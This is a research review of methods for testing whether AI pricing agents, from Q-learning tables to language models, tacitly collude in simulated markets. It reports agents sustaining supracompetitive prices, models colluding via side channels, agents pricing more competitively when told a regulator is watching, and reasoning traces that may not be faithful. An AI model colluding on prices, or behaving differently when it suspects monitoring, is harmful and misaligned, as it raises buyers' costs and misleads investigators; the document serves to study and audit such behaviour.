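They then forced an agent to raise its price to the joint-profit level. A higher price benefits the rival, which has no reason to discourage it. Yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they had after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this reaction to price rises in the same market. They also found that when the price grid extended further below the Nash price, agents that had settled at very low prices punished price increases towards the Nash level.

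The return to the old price was almost inevitable. Two frozen agents respond only to their last prices, and there are only 225 possible pairs of these, so the agents follow a fixed route from any starting pair and must eventually repeat themselves. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, every starting point led that pair to the same final price or cycle, so these agents would return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

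For comparison, the researchers filled the agents' tables with random numbers. These untrained pairs returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70.4 percent of trials, versus 99.2 percent for trained pairs. Treating a return to the old price as evidence of punishment would therefore produce false positives in about 70 percent of trials with random tables. Trained pairs did recover faster, in about 5 rounds instead of 14, and more often to a high price.

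However, agents that react to price rises and always return to the same price may still be punishing price cuts. Suppose two agents each charge 1.78 if their last prices were equal and 1.61 if they were different. After any one-sided change, up or down, both charge 1.61 for one round and then return to 1.78. An agent that cuts its price to 1.61 gains 0.032 and then loses 0.047 in the next round. With δ = 0.95, changing prices over more rounds does no better, so this rule deters every possible cut.

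Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may react to any departure from the usual price. Epivent and Lambin make a similar point, but note that documented human cartels do not behave this way. An investigator should therefore treat a hostile response to a price rise as a reason for doubt, and check whether the agents could have done better.

### Matching agents with strangers

An agent that has learned a general rule for sustaining high prices should be able to use it with new partners. The researchers tested this by pairing frozen agents from different training runs. The average collusion index, computed on prices, fell from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 with a new one. It fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so a difference in learned prices does not by itself explain the drop.

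Eschenbaum and co-authors had earlier run this test in a version of the market with 20 possible prices and found that agents returned to the Nash price on average. However, agents that could remember only their own last price kept prices high with new partners. In the original experiment, Calvano and colleagues had also matched agents with strangers, but let them continue learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time. Separating firms' algorithms might therefore lower prices only temporarily.

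Stranger matching, which pairs each agent with an unfamiliar competitor, can rule out some innocent explanations for high prices. If two agents charge 1.78 because their true cost is 1.35, each should charge about the same against any other competitor with that cost. Two memoryless agents that never discovered a profitable price cut should also stay at 1.78. If prices collapse instead, the high price depends on how these particular agents respond to each other.

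That dependence could still involve punishment. Two firms can have a private understanding about what counts as a price cut and how to respond to it, which neither could use with a stranger. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that such a convention belongs to the pair rather than to either agent, which makes it hard to treat as a strategy that one firm has adopted. This matters for deciding whom to hold responsible, but it does not show that neither agent would respond to the other's price cut.

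Another of their tests has the same limitation. They paired each agent with a scripted opponent that starts at a cooperative price and switches permanently to the Nash price if the agent undercuts it. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it, and those agents never cooperated again. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents have no working model of their opponent. But a frozen agent can't learn about a new opponent, so its failure to anticipate this one is weak evidence of what it learned from its own partner.

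The agents had enough memory to punish each other. The researchers wrote two punishing rules by hand, one that forgives a price cut and one that does not, and both fit into tables the same size as the trained agents'. The trained tables looked much less orderly, with little pattern in the prices they prescribed after a departure from the usual price. Agents probably rarely visit those situations once they stop experimenting, so many entries are based on a few early trials.

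### Looking for the best plan

The standard test considers only a one-round price cut, after which the agent goes back to its old policy. A firm could deviate in more elaborate ways, such as cutting its price again just as the rival's price starts to recover. Den Boer and co-authors showed that the drop-and-return pattern can arise when the agents' policies are not best replies to each other, and argued that a proper test would check every possible deviation. They did this for markets with two prices, but with 15 prices there are too many possible policies to list.

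Dynamic programming avoids listing them. The investigator freezes one agent and works out the most the other could earn from each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices. The value of each pair satisfies

value now = the largest possible sum of (profit this round + 0.95 × value of the next pair)

where the frozen agent's table determines its own part of the next pair. Starting from any guess, the investigator can recalculate all 225 values repeatedly until they stop changing. The prices that give the largest sums are the best plan against that agent.

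Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used this calculation to get the average gain of 17.5 percent mentioned earlier. The median gain was 16.2 percent and the maximum was 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already following the best plan, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium along the path the agents followed, and that agents gave up only 0.2 percent of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation measured the profit from changing one price and then returning to the agent's old policy. That policy may be poor in the unfamiliar situations that follow a price cut, so a single change can look unprofitable when a complete new plan would be profitable.

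Part of the gain also comes from incomplete training. When the researchers trained five pairs until their policies had stopped changing, as in the original experiment, the average gain fell to 10.4 percent. One-round cuts were unprofitable in all five. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the lower figure is probably fairer to compare with the 2020 results.

The size of the gain suggests that the best plans involve more than undercutting. If both agents charge 1.78 and one cuts to 1.61, it earns 10 percent more until the rival responds. To gain 17.5 percent, it would have to get the rival to charge more than 1.78 in some rounds, presumably by steering it towards one of the erratic entries in its table. An agent that learned to do this would be exploiting its rival, but buyers might not pay less.

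### A checklist of controls

An investigator who sees prices drop and recover after a forced cut could run these further checks before calling it punishment:

| Check | Procedure | Reason to doubt punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Upward shock | Force an agent to raise its price | The rival responds as it would to a cut |
| Random policies | Repeat the test with random tables | They return as often and as quickly as the trained agents |
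| Strangers | Match frozen agents from separate training runs | Prices stay high, which suggests that they don't depend on the partner |
| Self-interested reply | Compare the response with the rival's most profitable price | The response costs the rival nothing |
| Best plan | Compute the best reply to the frozen partner | A better plan exists, especially one based on simple price cuts |

The upward shock comes from Epivent and Lambin. The test that matches agents with strangers while learning is switched off comes from Eschenbaum and co-authors, and the search over all deviations comes from den Boer and co-authors. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso added the random tables and made the search feasible with 15 prices. The comparison with a self-interested reply follows from Dorner's distinction between punishment and ordinary competition.

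Not all of these checks work on other software. An investigator can compute the best plan exactly against a table with 225 rows. An agent that considers continuous prices or a long history has too many possible situations for an exact calculation, so the investigator would have to train another agent to look for a profitable plan. Finding one would show that the price was not fully protected, but failing to find one might only mean that the search was poor.

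### Deep-learning agents that follow price rises

Some agents do distinguish between price cuts and price rises. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained pairs of deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network instead of a table. Each agent sees a summary of the last eight rounds, including both agents' current price levels, whether the rival has been raising or lowering its price, and for how long. It then chooses from six moves relative to the rival's price, such as matching it or undercutting it by one step.

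Across 100 training runs, the average price was 1.646, or 0.38 on the price-based collusion index. Banerjee then moved the rival's price up or down by two or three steps of about 0.079 each and held it there for five rounds. The table compares the average responses with the change in the most profitable one-round price, calculated for a rival that starts at 1.646.

| Change in rival's price | Agent's response | Change in most profitable price |
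|---|---|---|
| −0.236 | −0.074 | −0.10 |
| −0.157 | −0.057 | −0.07 |
| +0.157 | +0.099 | +0.07 |
| +0.236 | +0.066 | +0.10 |

Banerjee interprets this pattern as agents punishing price cuts and accommodating price rises. The pattern differs from the Q-learning agents' indiscriminate response and would pass the upward-shock check, but it doesn't distinguish punishment from competitive parallel pricing. Competing firms would also follow their rivals in both directions, and the agents lowered their prices by less than self-interest alone would suggest.

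A separate test provides better evidence. Starting from the same high prices, Banerjee forced one seller to make a deep cut and found that its later losses outweighed the immediate gain. Banerjee then trained new agents in a market where a seller that cut its price deeply enough could serve a group of buyers committed to that price for several rounds, which protected part of the seller's income from retaliation. The deep cut became profitable, and the average price fell from 11.75 to 6.23 percent above the Nash price.

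If fear of retaliation was keeping prices high, protecting sellers from it should lower prices, and prices did fall. But the committed buyers are also a reward for cutting prices, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from weaker retaliation. A useful comparison would be to give sellers an immediate bonus of the same value, with no protection in later rounds.

### False alarms near the competitive price

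Frick tested a more advanced kind of learner, the soft actor-critic, which chooses from a continuous range of prices and adjusts how much it experiments. Over 100 training runs, Frick forced each agent in turn to make a one-round cut at several points during training:

| Training rounds | Share of cuts that did not pay |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41 percent |
| 20,000 | 32 percent |
| 30,000 | 29 percent |
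| 40,000 | 31 percent |
| 50,000 | 36 percent |

The share was highest at 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to Nash. An investigator who treated every unprofitable cut as evidence of collusion would have flagged more agents then than at the end of training, when prices were higher.

This happens because a price cut near the Nash price gains almost nothing. If both agents charge 1.49, the most profitable cut is to about 1.48, which raises that round's profit by only 0.04 percent. Almost any small fall in the rival's price then makes the total negative. Investigators can avoid such false alarms by counting a test only if the cut would have produced a worthwhile gain if the rival had not responded. The study of simulated electricity markets discussed earlier used a similar condition to choose which markets to test.

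Very small gains also need careful interpretation. Frick reports that the price cuts that raised profit typically did so by hundredths of a percent, but this figure is small partly because it averages any one-round gain over 100 rounds. Frick's agents ended with an average profit index of about 0.30, which corresponds to a common price near 1.56. The best cut from that price raises profit by 0.9 percent in one round, or 0.009 percent when averaged over 100 rounds. A gain of that size could therefore mean that the rival did not respond at all.

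The test works better on agents that charge high prices unconditionally. Frick also trained agents with proximal policy optimisation, another learning method, and they reached a profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds. These agents kept prices high without learning to punish price cuts. A rival could profitably undercut them, so the test would correctly indicate a learning failure despite the high index.

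### The case for calling it genuine collusion

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the objection that prices might be drifting back to a resting point. They replied that after a small cut, both agents lowered their prices further in the next round before recovering. This would be strange in a system that moves smoothly back to rest, but makes sense as punishment. The argument is weaker against the later audit, because a table with 225 entries can send prices in almost any direction on their way back, so they can overshoot without a punishment rule.

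The average price reduction after a cut was larger in experiments where agents earned more from high prices, with a correlation of 0.76. This is partly because higher prices had further to fall. Agents that started at 1.97 reduced their prices by 17 to 21 percent, while agents that started at 1.62 reduced theirs by 4 to 8 percent, but both ended up at around 1.50 to 1.65.

Their evidence on memory and patience is stronger. Agents without memory can't respond to a rival's price cut, and agents that value only the current round's profit aren't deterred by a later response. When the researchers removed the agents' memory, the profit index was only slightly above the level that the coarse price grid would produce by itself. When they lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell from more than 0.80 to 0.16. Poor exploration alone would not easily explain why high prices depended so much on memory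 and patience. The evidence is not entirely consistent, since the index rose again slightly when δ fell further, which the researchers attribute to δ's effect on the speed of learning.

Frick argues similarly about the agents whose forced price cuts were unprofitable. In those runs, the rival lowered its price for a round, and both agents then gradually returned to the high price. Selection explains some of this regularity, because a cut that is profitable in its own round can be unprofitable overall only if it lowers profits in later rounds. But 83 percent of the unprofitable cuts remained unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five rounds, so the result does not depend entirely on testing a very brief cut.

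Frick also maps how one pair of agents would respond from every possible combination of prices. A small cut leads back to the high price, while a large one leads to a lasting price near the Nash level. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the cut, unlike in the Q-learning pairs that always return to the same prices. Other pairs had one or two prices at which they could settle, but Frick does not report how many had two.

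The remaining disagreement is mostly about which price changes a punishment has to deter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not deny that the agents' responses discourage simple cuts. They object that the agents never find a better plan, which would earn 17.5 percent more, so the high price is partly a learning failure. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the agents are playing optimally. But a manager testing the market would probably try a lower price for a while, see profits fall, and raise the price again. Finding the better plan would require a detailed record of how the rival responds in situations that almost never occur, and the rival would have to stop learning while the firm used the plan.

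## Deviation tests on language-model agents

A language-model agent's next price depends on its instructions, the price history it can see and the notes it wrote in earlier rounds. An investigator can't freeze the agent by copying its table, as they can with a Q-learning agent, because it has none. The agent may also give different answers to identical text.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of that randomness, but it can distort the market. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) used a temperature of 0.7 because four copies of a small Qwen model behaved identically at zero. Testing at the firm's own setting is safer, since a test at zero could create lockstep pricing that doesn't exist in the real market.

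A price cut also stays visible for longer. The Q-learning agents in the previous section saw only the last round's prices, but a language model may see the last 20, 30 or 100 rounds. The model could return to its old price and still respond differently to its rival many rounds later.

### Branching a saved context

The forced-deviation test can be adapted as follows:

1. Let the agents play until prices settle. Save everything each agent would receive next, including its notes, along with the model version and sampling settings.
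2. Make two sets of copies. In one set, lower one firm's latest price and recalculate both firms' sales and profits for that round. Leave the other set unchanged.
3. Run every copy forward for the same number of rounds.
4. Compare the two sets, looking at the whole distribution of the rival's later prices and at the cutter's total profit.
5. Repeat from other runs that started independently, and again with a price rise.

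When the investigator imposes a price cut on an agent, the agent's history contains a price it never chose, and its notes may describe a different plan. The investigator can edit the notes or script the agent's next few prices, but should report which they did, since the choice could affect the result.

Suppose two agents have settled at 1.78 in the standard market, and the investigator lowers one agent's price to 1.61. This reduces the rival's most profitable price for the current round by about 0.07, so even a rival that ignored future rounds would respond. The rival's next price averages 1.78 in 40 unchanged copies, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 1.66 in 40 altered copies, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference is 0.12, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The whole interval is above 0.07, so the rival has cut its price by more than short-term self-interest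 explains. With only ten copies in each set, the interval would be about 0.04 to 0.20, which includes 0.07, and the test would be inconclusive.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) compares language-model agents' responses to a price cut with those of a self-interested rival. In its two-firm markets, such a rival would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.43 for every 1 that the other firm cut. A response counts as punishment only if it is larger than this and the original cut is unprofitable.

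Both conditions are needed. If the rival in the example lowered its price by only the competitive 0.07 for one round, and the cutter immediately returned to 1.78, the cutter would gain 0.032 and then lose about 0.038. The cut would be unprofitable even though the rival had not punished it.

Running more copies of one saved context measures that moment in that market more precisely, but it doesn't add new markets. Five runs with 40 copies each still count as five runs, so *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* calculates its intervals across sessions.

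### Two instructions, two price levels

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report the best-known experiment on language-model pricing agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They placed pairs of agents in the standard market for 300 rounds and studied the agents' prices and written plans, but did not force any price cuts. They have since added experiments with newer models, most recently in a version dated August 2026.

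In the main experiment, each firm had its own pricing agent, which ran on the 0613 version of GPT-4. Each round, the agent received its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, up to 100 rounds of history, and the plans and insights it had written the round before. It did not know the demand function or that its competitor was software. In some runs, the researchers multiplied all prices by 3.2 or 10 in case the model treated certain numbers differently.

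The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. It is sensible to check this before any deviation test, since a model that can't price a product on its own may charge too much by mistake. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it had its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both sets of notes between rounds. A branched test that saved the price history but not the notes would therefore test a different agent.

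The experiment compared two instructions, P1 and P2, which both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore many strategies. P1 also told the agent to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

Both instructions led to supracompetitive prices across 21 runs each. P2 agents' prices averaged 1.689 over the last 50 rounds, and their collusion index was 0.48 on prices and 0.55 on profits. P1 agents charged significantly more, sometimes above the joint-profit price, and earned close to the maximum joint profit. When the researchers asked fresh P1 agents whether undercutting usually sells more, all 20 answers were yes, so the prompts did not differ simply because P2 supplied a fact that P1 agents lacked.

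Fish and colleagues also paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent, which charged less and earned more. Any punishment by the P1 agent was therefore too weak to cancel the P2 agent's advantage, but the comparison doesn't show whether the P2 agent would have earned still more by matching the higher price.

In February 2026 they repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, which gives a price index of 0.70, but the profit index was only 0.43. Two firms that both charged 1.79 every time would have had a profit index of 0.89. Some pairs must have lost profit by setting prices too high or too far apart, which looks more like error than successful coordination.

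*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs for each instruction. P1 still led to higher prices than P2. With P1, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 percent ended above the joint-profit price. With P2, prices averaged below the Nash price. The effect of the wording seems fairly robust, but whether a given instruction leads to high prices depends on the model.

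### How strongly agents follow each other

Both studies also looked for punishment in the ordinary price data. They predicted each agent's price from its own previous price and its rival's, allowing for a different average level for each firm in each run.

| Model and rounds | Instruction | Weight on own last price | Weight on rival's last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 101–300 | P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 |
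| GPT-4, 101–300 | P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 101–300 | P1 | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 101–300 | P2 | 0.829 | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 2–150 | P1 | 0.610 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 2–150 | P2 | 0.269 | 0.526 |

Fish and colleagues consider the GPT-4 results consistent with rewards and punishments, because agents follow their rivals' prices up and down, and follow them more strongly under the instruction that leads to higher prices.

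The weights are too small to support much of that interpretation. If a rival cut its price by 0.17, a P1 agent would lower its next price by less than 0.02. If the rival kept the lower price permanently, the agent's price would eventually fall by only about 0.03, whereas a firm that cared only about current profit would lower its price by about 0.07. The regression mostly reflects small movements after prices have settled, so the agents might react much more strongly to a large cut, but establishing that would require a forced-deviation test.

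The DeepSeek results are even harder to interpret as punishment. The agents followed their rivals more closely under P2, which produced the lower prices. Their weight of 0.526 on the rival's price in the early rounds is also fairly close to the roughly 0.4 expected of self-interested firms near the Nash price. This looks like competitive parallel pricing, so a larger weight on the rival's price is not a reliable sign of collusion.

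### Planting a fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues also split the GPT-4 agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. They used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, to compare these 239 sentences with phrases about avoiding or starting a price war. By this measure, 221 were closer to the phrases about avoiding one. About 60 percent of the sentences in each group came from P1 agents.

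The researchers sorted all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. Sentences about maintaining prices and reacting to the competitor were more common in P1 plans, while sentences about undercutting and exploring were more common in P2 plans.

An agent might write about price wars without this affecting its prices, so the researchers tested whether it did. They returned to rounds 2 to 13 of the finished runs, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs. The increase was 0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents, perhaps because P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

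These opposite results are good evidence that the content of the plans matters, since erasing the old notes alone would have had the same effect in both experiments. The effect is modest. The increase of 0.039 is less than a fifth of the 0.216 by which P2 agents ended above the Nash price, and it comes from the first few rounds, before prices had settled. A trial that replaced the plan with a neutral sentence would have shown how much of the change came from losing the notes.

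The experiment measures what an agent does when it expects a price war. The branched price-cut test checks whether the rival would actually start one. If two agents each wrongly expected the other to respond with a price war, their shared mistake would keep prices high, which is closer to learning failure than to collusion.

Garra found a similar pattern in the DeepSeek plans, where 73.5 percent of the sentences about avoiding price wars came from P1 agents, but did not repeat the planting experiment.

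### Telling an agent to ignore the future

To vary δ, the weight on future profit, an experimenter can retrain a Q-learning agent or write a different δ in a language model's instructions. Keppo and colleagues did the latter with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, running each pairing ten times. Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled at an average price of 1.80, 22 percent above the Nash price of 1.47. Two myopic agents (δ = 0) settled at the Nash price, and a patient agent paired with a myopic one averaged 1.62.

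The myopic condition is useful because a rival's later response can't deter a myopic agent from cutting its price. If its rival charges 1.78, the agent should cut its price to 1.61. If it stays at 1.78, something other than collusion must explain the price. The agent may be anchoring (staying close to a number it has already seen), misjudging demand, or ignoring the instruction.

One of the mixed runs seems to include a little of this. The patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic agent about 1.60, although the myopic agent's most profitable price was 1.55. The mistake cost it less than 1 percent of its profit.

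The agents in these experiments had their instructions from the start, so the myopic pairs never built up a long record of stable high prices. A harder test for anchoring would be to take a saved context in which two patient agents have settled at 1.80, change only the instruction, setting δ = 0, and see whether prices fall.

A vague instruction to be less patient is not enough. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents, in a variant of P2, that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Prices barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. That may look like anchoring, but it is also what collusion would predict if the agents remained patient enough. In the simplest theory, where a cut leads to Nash prices forever, an agent keeps the high price if

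δ ≥ (profit from the cut − profit at the high price) / (profit from the cut − Nash profit)

For the cut from 1.78 to 1.61, the critical discount factor is (0.355 − 0.323) / (0.355 − 0.223), or 0.24. An agent that values the next round's profit only a quarter as much as this round's would still have reason not to cut its price.

The myopic instruction can also lower prices for the wrong reason. When Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, myopic pairs charged 1.046, barely above cost. Each firm would earn about a tenth of its Nash profit at that price, so the agents were not maximising current profit. Patient pairs charged 2.312, which is so high that the profit index would be only 0.14. The instruction moved prices, but the model may have associated short-term profit with low prices and long-term profit with high ones. An investigator should therefore check that the myopic agent can find its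 best one-round price. In a version of this check, the DeepSeek model was given the demand formula for a two-firm market and came within 5 percent of the Nash price in 88 of 100 answers.

### More sellers and different algorithms

High prices usually become harder to sustain as the number of firms grows, because each firm has more to gain by undercutting the rest. Keppo and colleagues report that the price lift fell to 3 percent with five sellers. But they measured every lift from the two-firm Nash price of 1.47, even though the Nash price falls as firms enter. The last two columns below correct for this.

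| Sellers | Average price | Reported lift | Nash price for that many sellers | Lift above that price | Collusion index on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

Five sellers therefore still priced well above the competitive level. The true figure is probably higher than 15 percent, because those runs never met the convergence rule and the researchers recorded only the lowest price in the final round. The index falls as the number of sellers rises above three, which supports the general conclusion that larger markets are less collusive, but not the claim that five agents price almost competitively.

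The three-seller result might also reflect a preference for round numbers. The joint-profit price in that market is 2.00, which a model might choose without any strategic reason. Rescaling the currency would help to test this, because at a scale of 3.2 the joint-profit price becomes 6.40, a less round number. Garra found no significant difference between currency scales in the two-seller DeepSeek runs, which is some evidence against a preference for particular numbers, although there were only seven runs at each scale.

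Keppo and colleagues also paired the language model with a Q-learning agent that they had trained against another Q-learning agent. Prices ended about 2 percent above Nash when the Q-learning agent's table stayed fixed and 8 percent above when the agent kept updating it. Both figures are again the lowest final prices from runs that did not converge. The researchers attribute the low prices to the two algorithms' inability to interpret each other's signals.

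They may be right, but most of the high prices also disappear when trained Q-learning agents meet unfamiliar Q-learning agents, as described in the previous section. The language model was both unfamiliar and a different kind of algorithm. To separate these two explanations, the investigator would pair the same frozen Q-learning agent with its original partner, with a Q-learning agent from another run, and with the language model. Only a difference between the last two pairings would suggest that the type of algorithm matters.

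### From the sandbox to the firm

All of these markets are much simpler than real ones. Demand follows one formula, costs rarely change, and the agent only sets a price. *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run simulated shops, notes that earlier business simulations did not combine pricing with sourcing, stock, delivery, customer service and legal compliance. In a real shop, an agent might cut its price to clear unsold stock, and its rival might recognise that and not respond, but a simulated market with unlimited stock can't test this.

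A simple sandbox can also lead researchers to underestimate collusion. Fish and colleagues let their agents interact only through prices, but they mention an Andon Labs experiment in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

The firm's own instructions matter at least as much as the market, because P1 and P2 agents behaved so differently. An investigator needs the exact text of those instructions, the memory system, the model version and any tools the agent can use. Asking the model how it would behave can't replace this information. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not.

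A model may also recognise the sandbox as a test and behave differently. Some simulations make the test easy to recognise. Lee's instructions refer to "Firm A" and to a game with an unknown number of rounds, which would be unlikely in a real shop's instructions. The standard market's costs and demand settings also appear in many published papers, so a model might know the expected answer. Keppo and colleagues changed the settings in their preliminary checks to guard against this, but used the familiar ones in their main experiments.

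No published study appears to have measured how often pricing agents recognise a simulated market as a test, or how much this changes their prices. The nearest evidence comes from Garra, who told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise persistently high prices. Under P1, the collusion index on prices fell from 0.57 to 0.24, with seven runs in each condition. Because the warning mentioned penalties as well as monitoring, the result doesn't show what agents would do if they merely suspected that someone was watching. But it suggests that a model that inferred it was under investigation could look more competitive than it normally is.

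The bias could also go the other way. A model that recognises a textbook pricing game may play the collusive strategy described in its training data, even if it would never do so while managing a shop. The test could therefore be misleading whether or not it finds signs of collusion.

Investigators could measure how well the model recognizes tests by mixing contexts from the sandbox with contexts from the firm's real records and asking separate copies of the model which ones are tests. The copies should be separate because the question might affect later prices. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the model's answers don't distinguish sandbox contexts from real ones. If the AUROC is much higher, investigators can remove the most obvious clues that a context is a test and check whether prices change.

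Starting the branched test from the firm's real records would be better still. The agent would then have its usual instructions and a real price history, and only the price cut and the rounds after it would be artificial. The investigator would still need an estimate of demand to calculate sales in those rounds, and access to the rival's agent to find out how it would respond.

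## Reading the agents' reasoning traces

A deviation test measures how an agent responds to a price cut, but two agents can respond in the same way for different reasons. A language model usually writes a reasoning trace before it gives a price, and the trace may include its reason. Antitrust cases against human managers often depend on emails and minutes, and a reasoning trace seems to be the nearest equivalent. However, the trace may not be faithful, because a model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its price.

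### Coding the traces

An investigator could audit traces as follows:

1. Keep everything the agent read and wrote in each round, including its instructions, price history, notes, messages and final price. Record whether the provider supplied the full trace or only a summary.
2. Write the coding scheme before looking at any profits.
3. Draw a random sample of rounds, and separately collect the rounds in which the agent changed its price sharply.
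4. Have at least two people and one language model code each trace without knowing the firm, the model or how profitable the market was.
5. Measure how far the coders agree beyond chance.
6. Compare the codes with the agents' behaviour, ideally in a forced-deviation test.

The scheme has to separate an agent that matches its rival because that pays now from one that holds its price so that the rival will too. These codes would do it:

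| Code | The agent's stated reason for its price |
|---|---|
| Current profit | This price should earn the most this round, given what the rival charges |
| Restraint | A lower price would earn more now, but the rival would respond |
| Punishment | A very low price loses money now but will discourage the rival from cutting again |
| Habit | This price has worked before, and the agent considers no alternative |
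| Unclear | None of these, or several at once |

Restraint and punishment suggest tacit collusion, current profit suggests competitive parallel pricing, and habit suggests a learning failure.

Revealing statements can be rare. In the GPT-4 plans that Fish and colleagues studied, about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war. If an agent explains its restraint in only 1 percent of rounds, a random sample of 100 rounds will miss it 37 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to have a language model label every round and have people check a sample of the labels, including some from rounds the model labeled innocent.

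Raw agreement between coders can be misleading when most traces are innocent. Suppose two coders each code 20 of 100 traces as restraint, and 15 of these are the same traces. They agree on 90 traces, but they would agree on 68 on average if they assigned their codes at random. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, is (90 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

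### Two traces that lead to the same price

The two traces below are invented. In both, the agent sells in the standard market and its rival charged 1.78 last round. The first agent's unit cost is 1.35.

> The competitor is at 1.78 again. At 1.70 I would sell more but earn about 0.173 instead of 0.178, and 1.85 is worse too. I'll match at 1.78.

The second agent's unit cost is 1.

> The competitor is at 1.78 again. At 1.61 I would earn about 0.355 this round instead of 0.323, but then they would cut too and we would both lose. I'll match at 1.78 so that they stay there.

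The first trace gets the code for current profit and the second gets the code for restraint. A search for words such as "match" or "competitor" would flag both, so coders need to look for two claims: that a price cut would raise profit now, and that the rival's later response is the reason not to make it.

As Garra points out, a correlation between traces and prices isn't enough to show that the stated reason is the real one. To check, the investigator can return to each saved context and add a credible statement that the rival's price will stay at 1.78 whatever happens. The second agent should now cut its price to about 1.61, while the first should stay at 1.78. If the second agent also stays at 1.78, either it doesn't believe the statement or its trace was unfaithful.

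### Lee and Park's nine models

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, asked whether the models that collude most also have the least faithful traces. They tested three commercial language models and six smaller open ones in the standard market. Each run lasted 300 rounds, with copies of the same model running every firm. Each model had six or ten runs with two firms, split between two prompts, one of which reminded the agent that a lower price may attract customers. Eight of the models also had six runs each with three firms.

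The first of Lee and Park's two measures, structural faithfulness, compares the causes an agent writes about with those inferred from the market data. In the two-firm market, a separate language model read every trace and listed causal claims, such as that the rival's price affects the agent's own demand. Lee and Park counted a claim if it appeared in at least five of the 300 rounds. To infer causes from the market data, they mainly used Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one variable help to predict another. They then compared the two lists for four variables: the agent's price, demand and profit, and its rival's price.

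The score, in the version that fits most of the published figures, is

structural faithfulness = (3J + 2φ + 1) / 6

where J is the number of linked pairs of variables that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either, and φ is the share of common links that point in the same direction. Suppose an agent's traces link four pairs of variables, the data link four, and three are the same. Then J is 3/5. If two of those three links point the same way, φ is 2/3 and the score is 0.69.

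Their other measure, the intent gap, compares the intent expressed in the traces with the prices set. Word lists classify each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral. Each price counts as competitive if it is clearly below the rival's last price, cooperative if clearly above, and neutral if about equal. The intent gap measures how much the shares of traces in the three categories differ from the shares of prices over the whole run, from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap.

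| Model | Profit index, two firms, as reported | Same, recalculated | Structural faithfulness, two firms | Intent gap, two firms | Profit index, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.678 | 0.096 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.30 | 0.937 | 0.232 | 0.271 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.370 | 0.08 | 0.861 | 0.029 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.181 | −0.14 | 0.892 | 0.226 | 0.096 |
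| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.298 | −0.69 | 0.856 | 0.333 | −0.548 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.815 | −1.29 | 0.773 | 0.463 | −0.684 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.887 | −1.38 | 0.681 | 0.334 | not run |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.134 | −1.66 | 0.699 | 0.411 | −0.585 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.196 | −2.90 | 0.672 | 0.352 | −1.573 |

The recalculated column corrects what seems to be an error in the benchmarks. Lee and Park give each firm's profit as 0.183 at the Nash price and 0.316 at the joint-profit price, but the market they describe gives 0.2229 and 0.3375. With their figures, two firms would score 0.30 if both charged the Nash price and 1.16 if both charged the joint-profit price. The highest score they report for any round is 1.161, so they probably used those figures.

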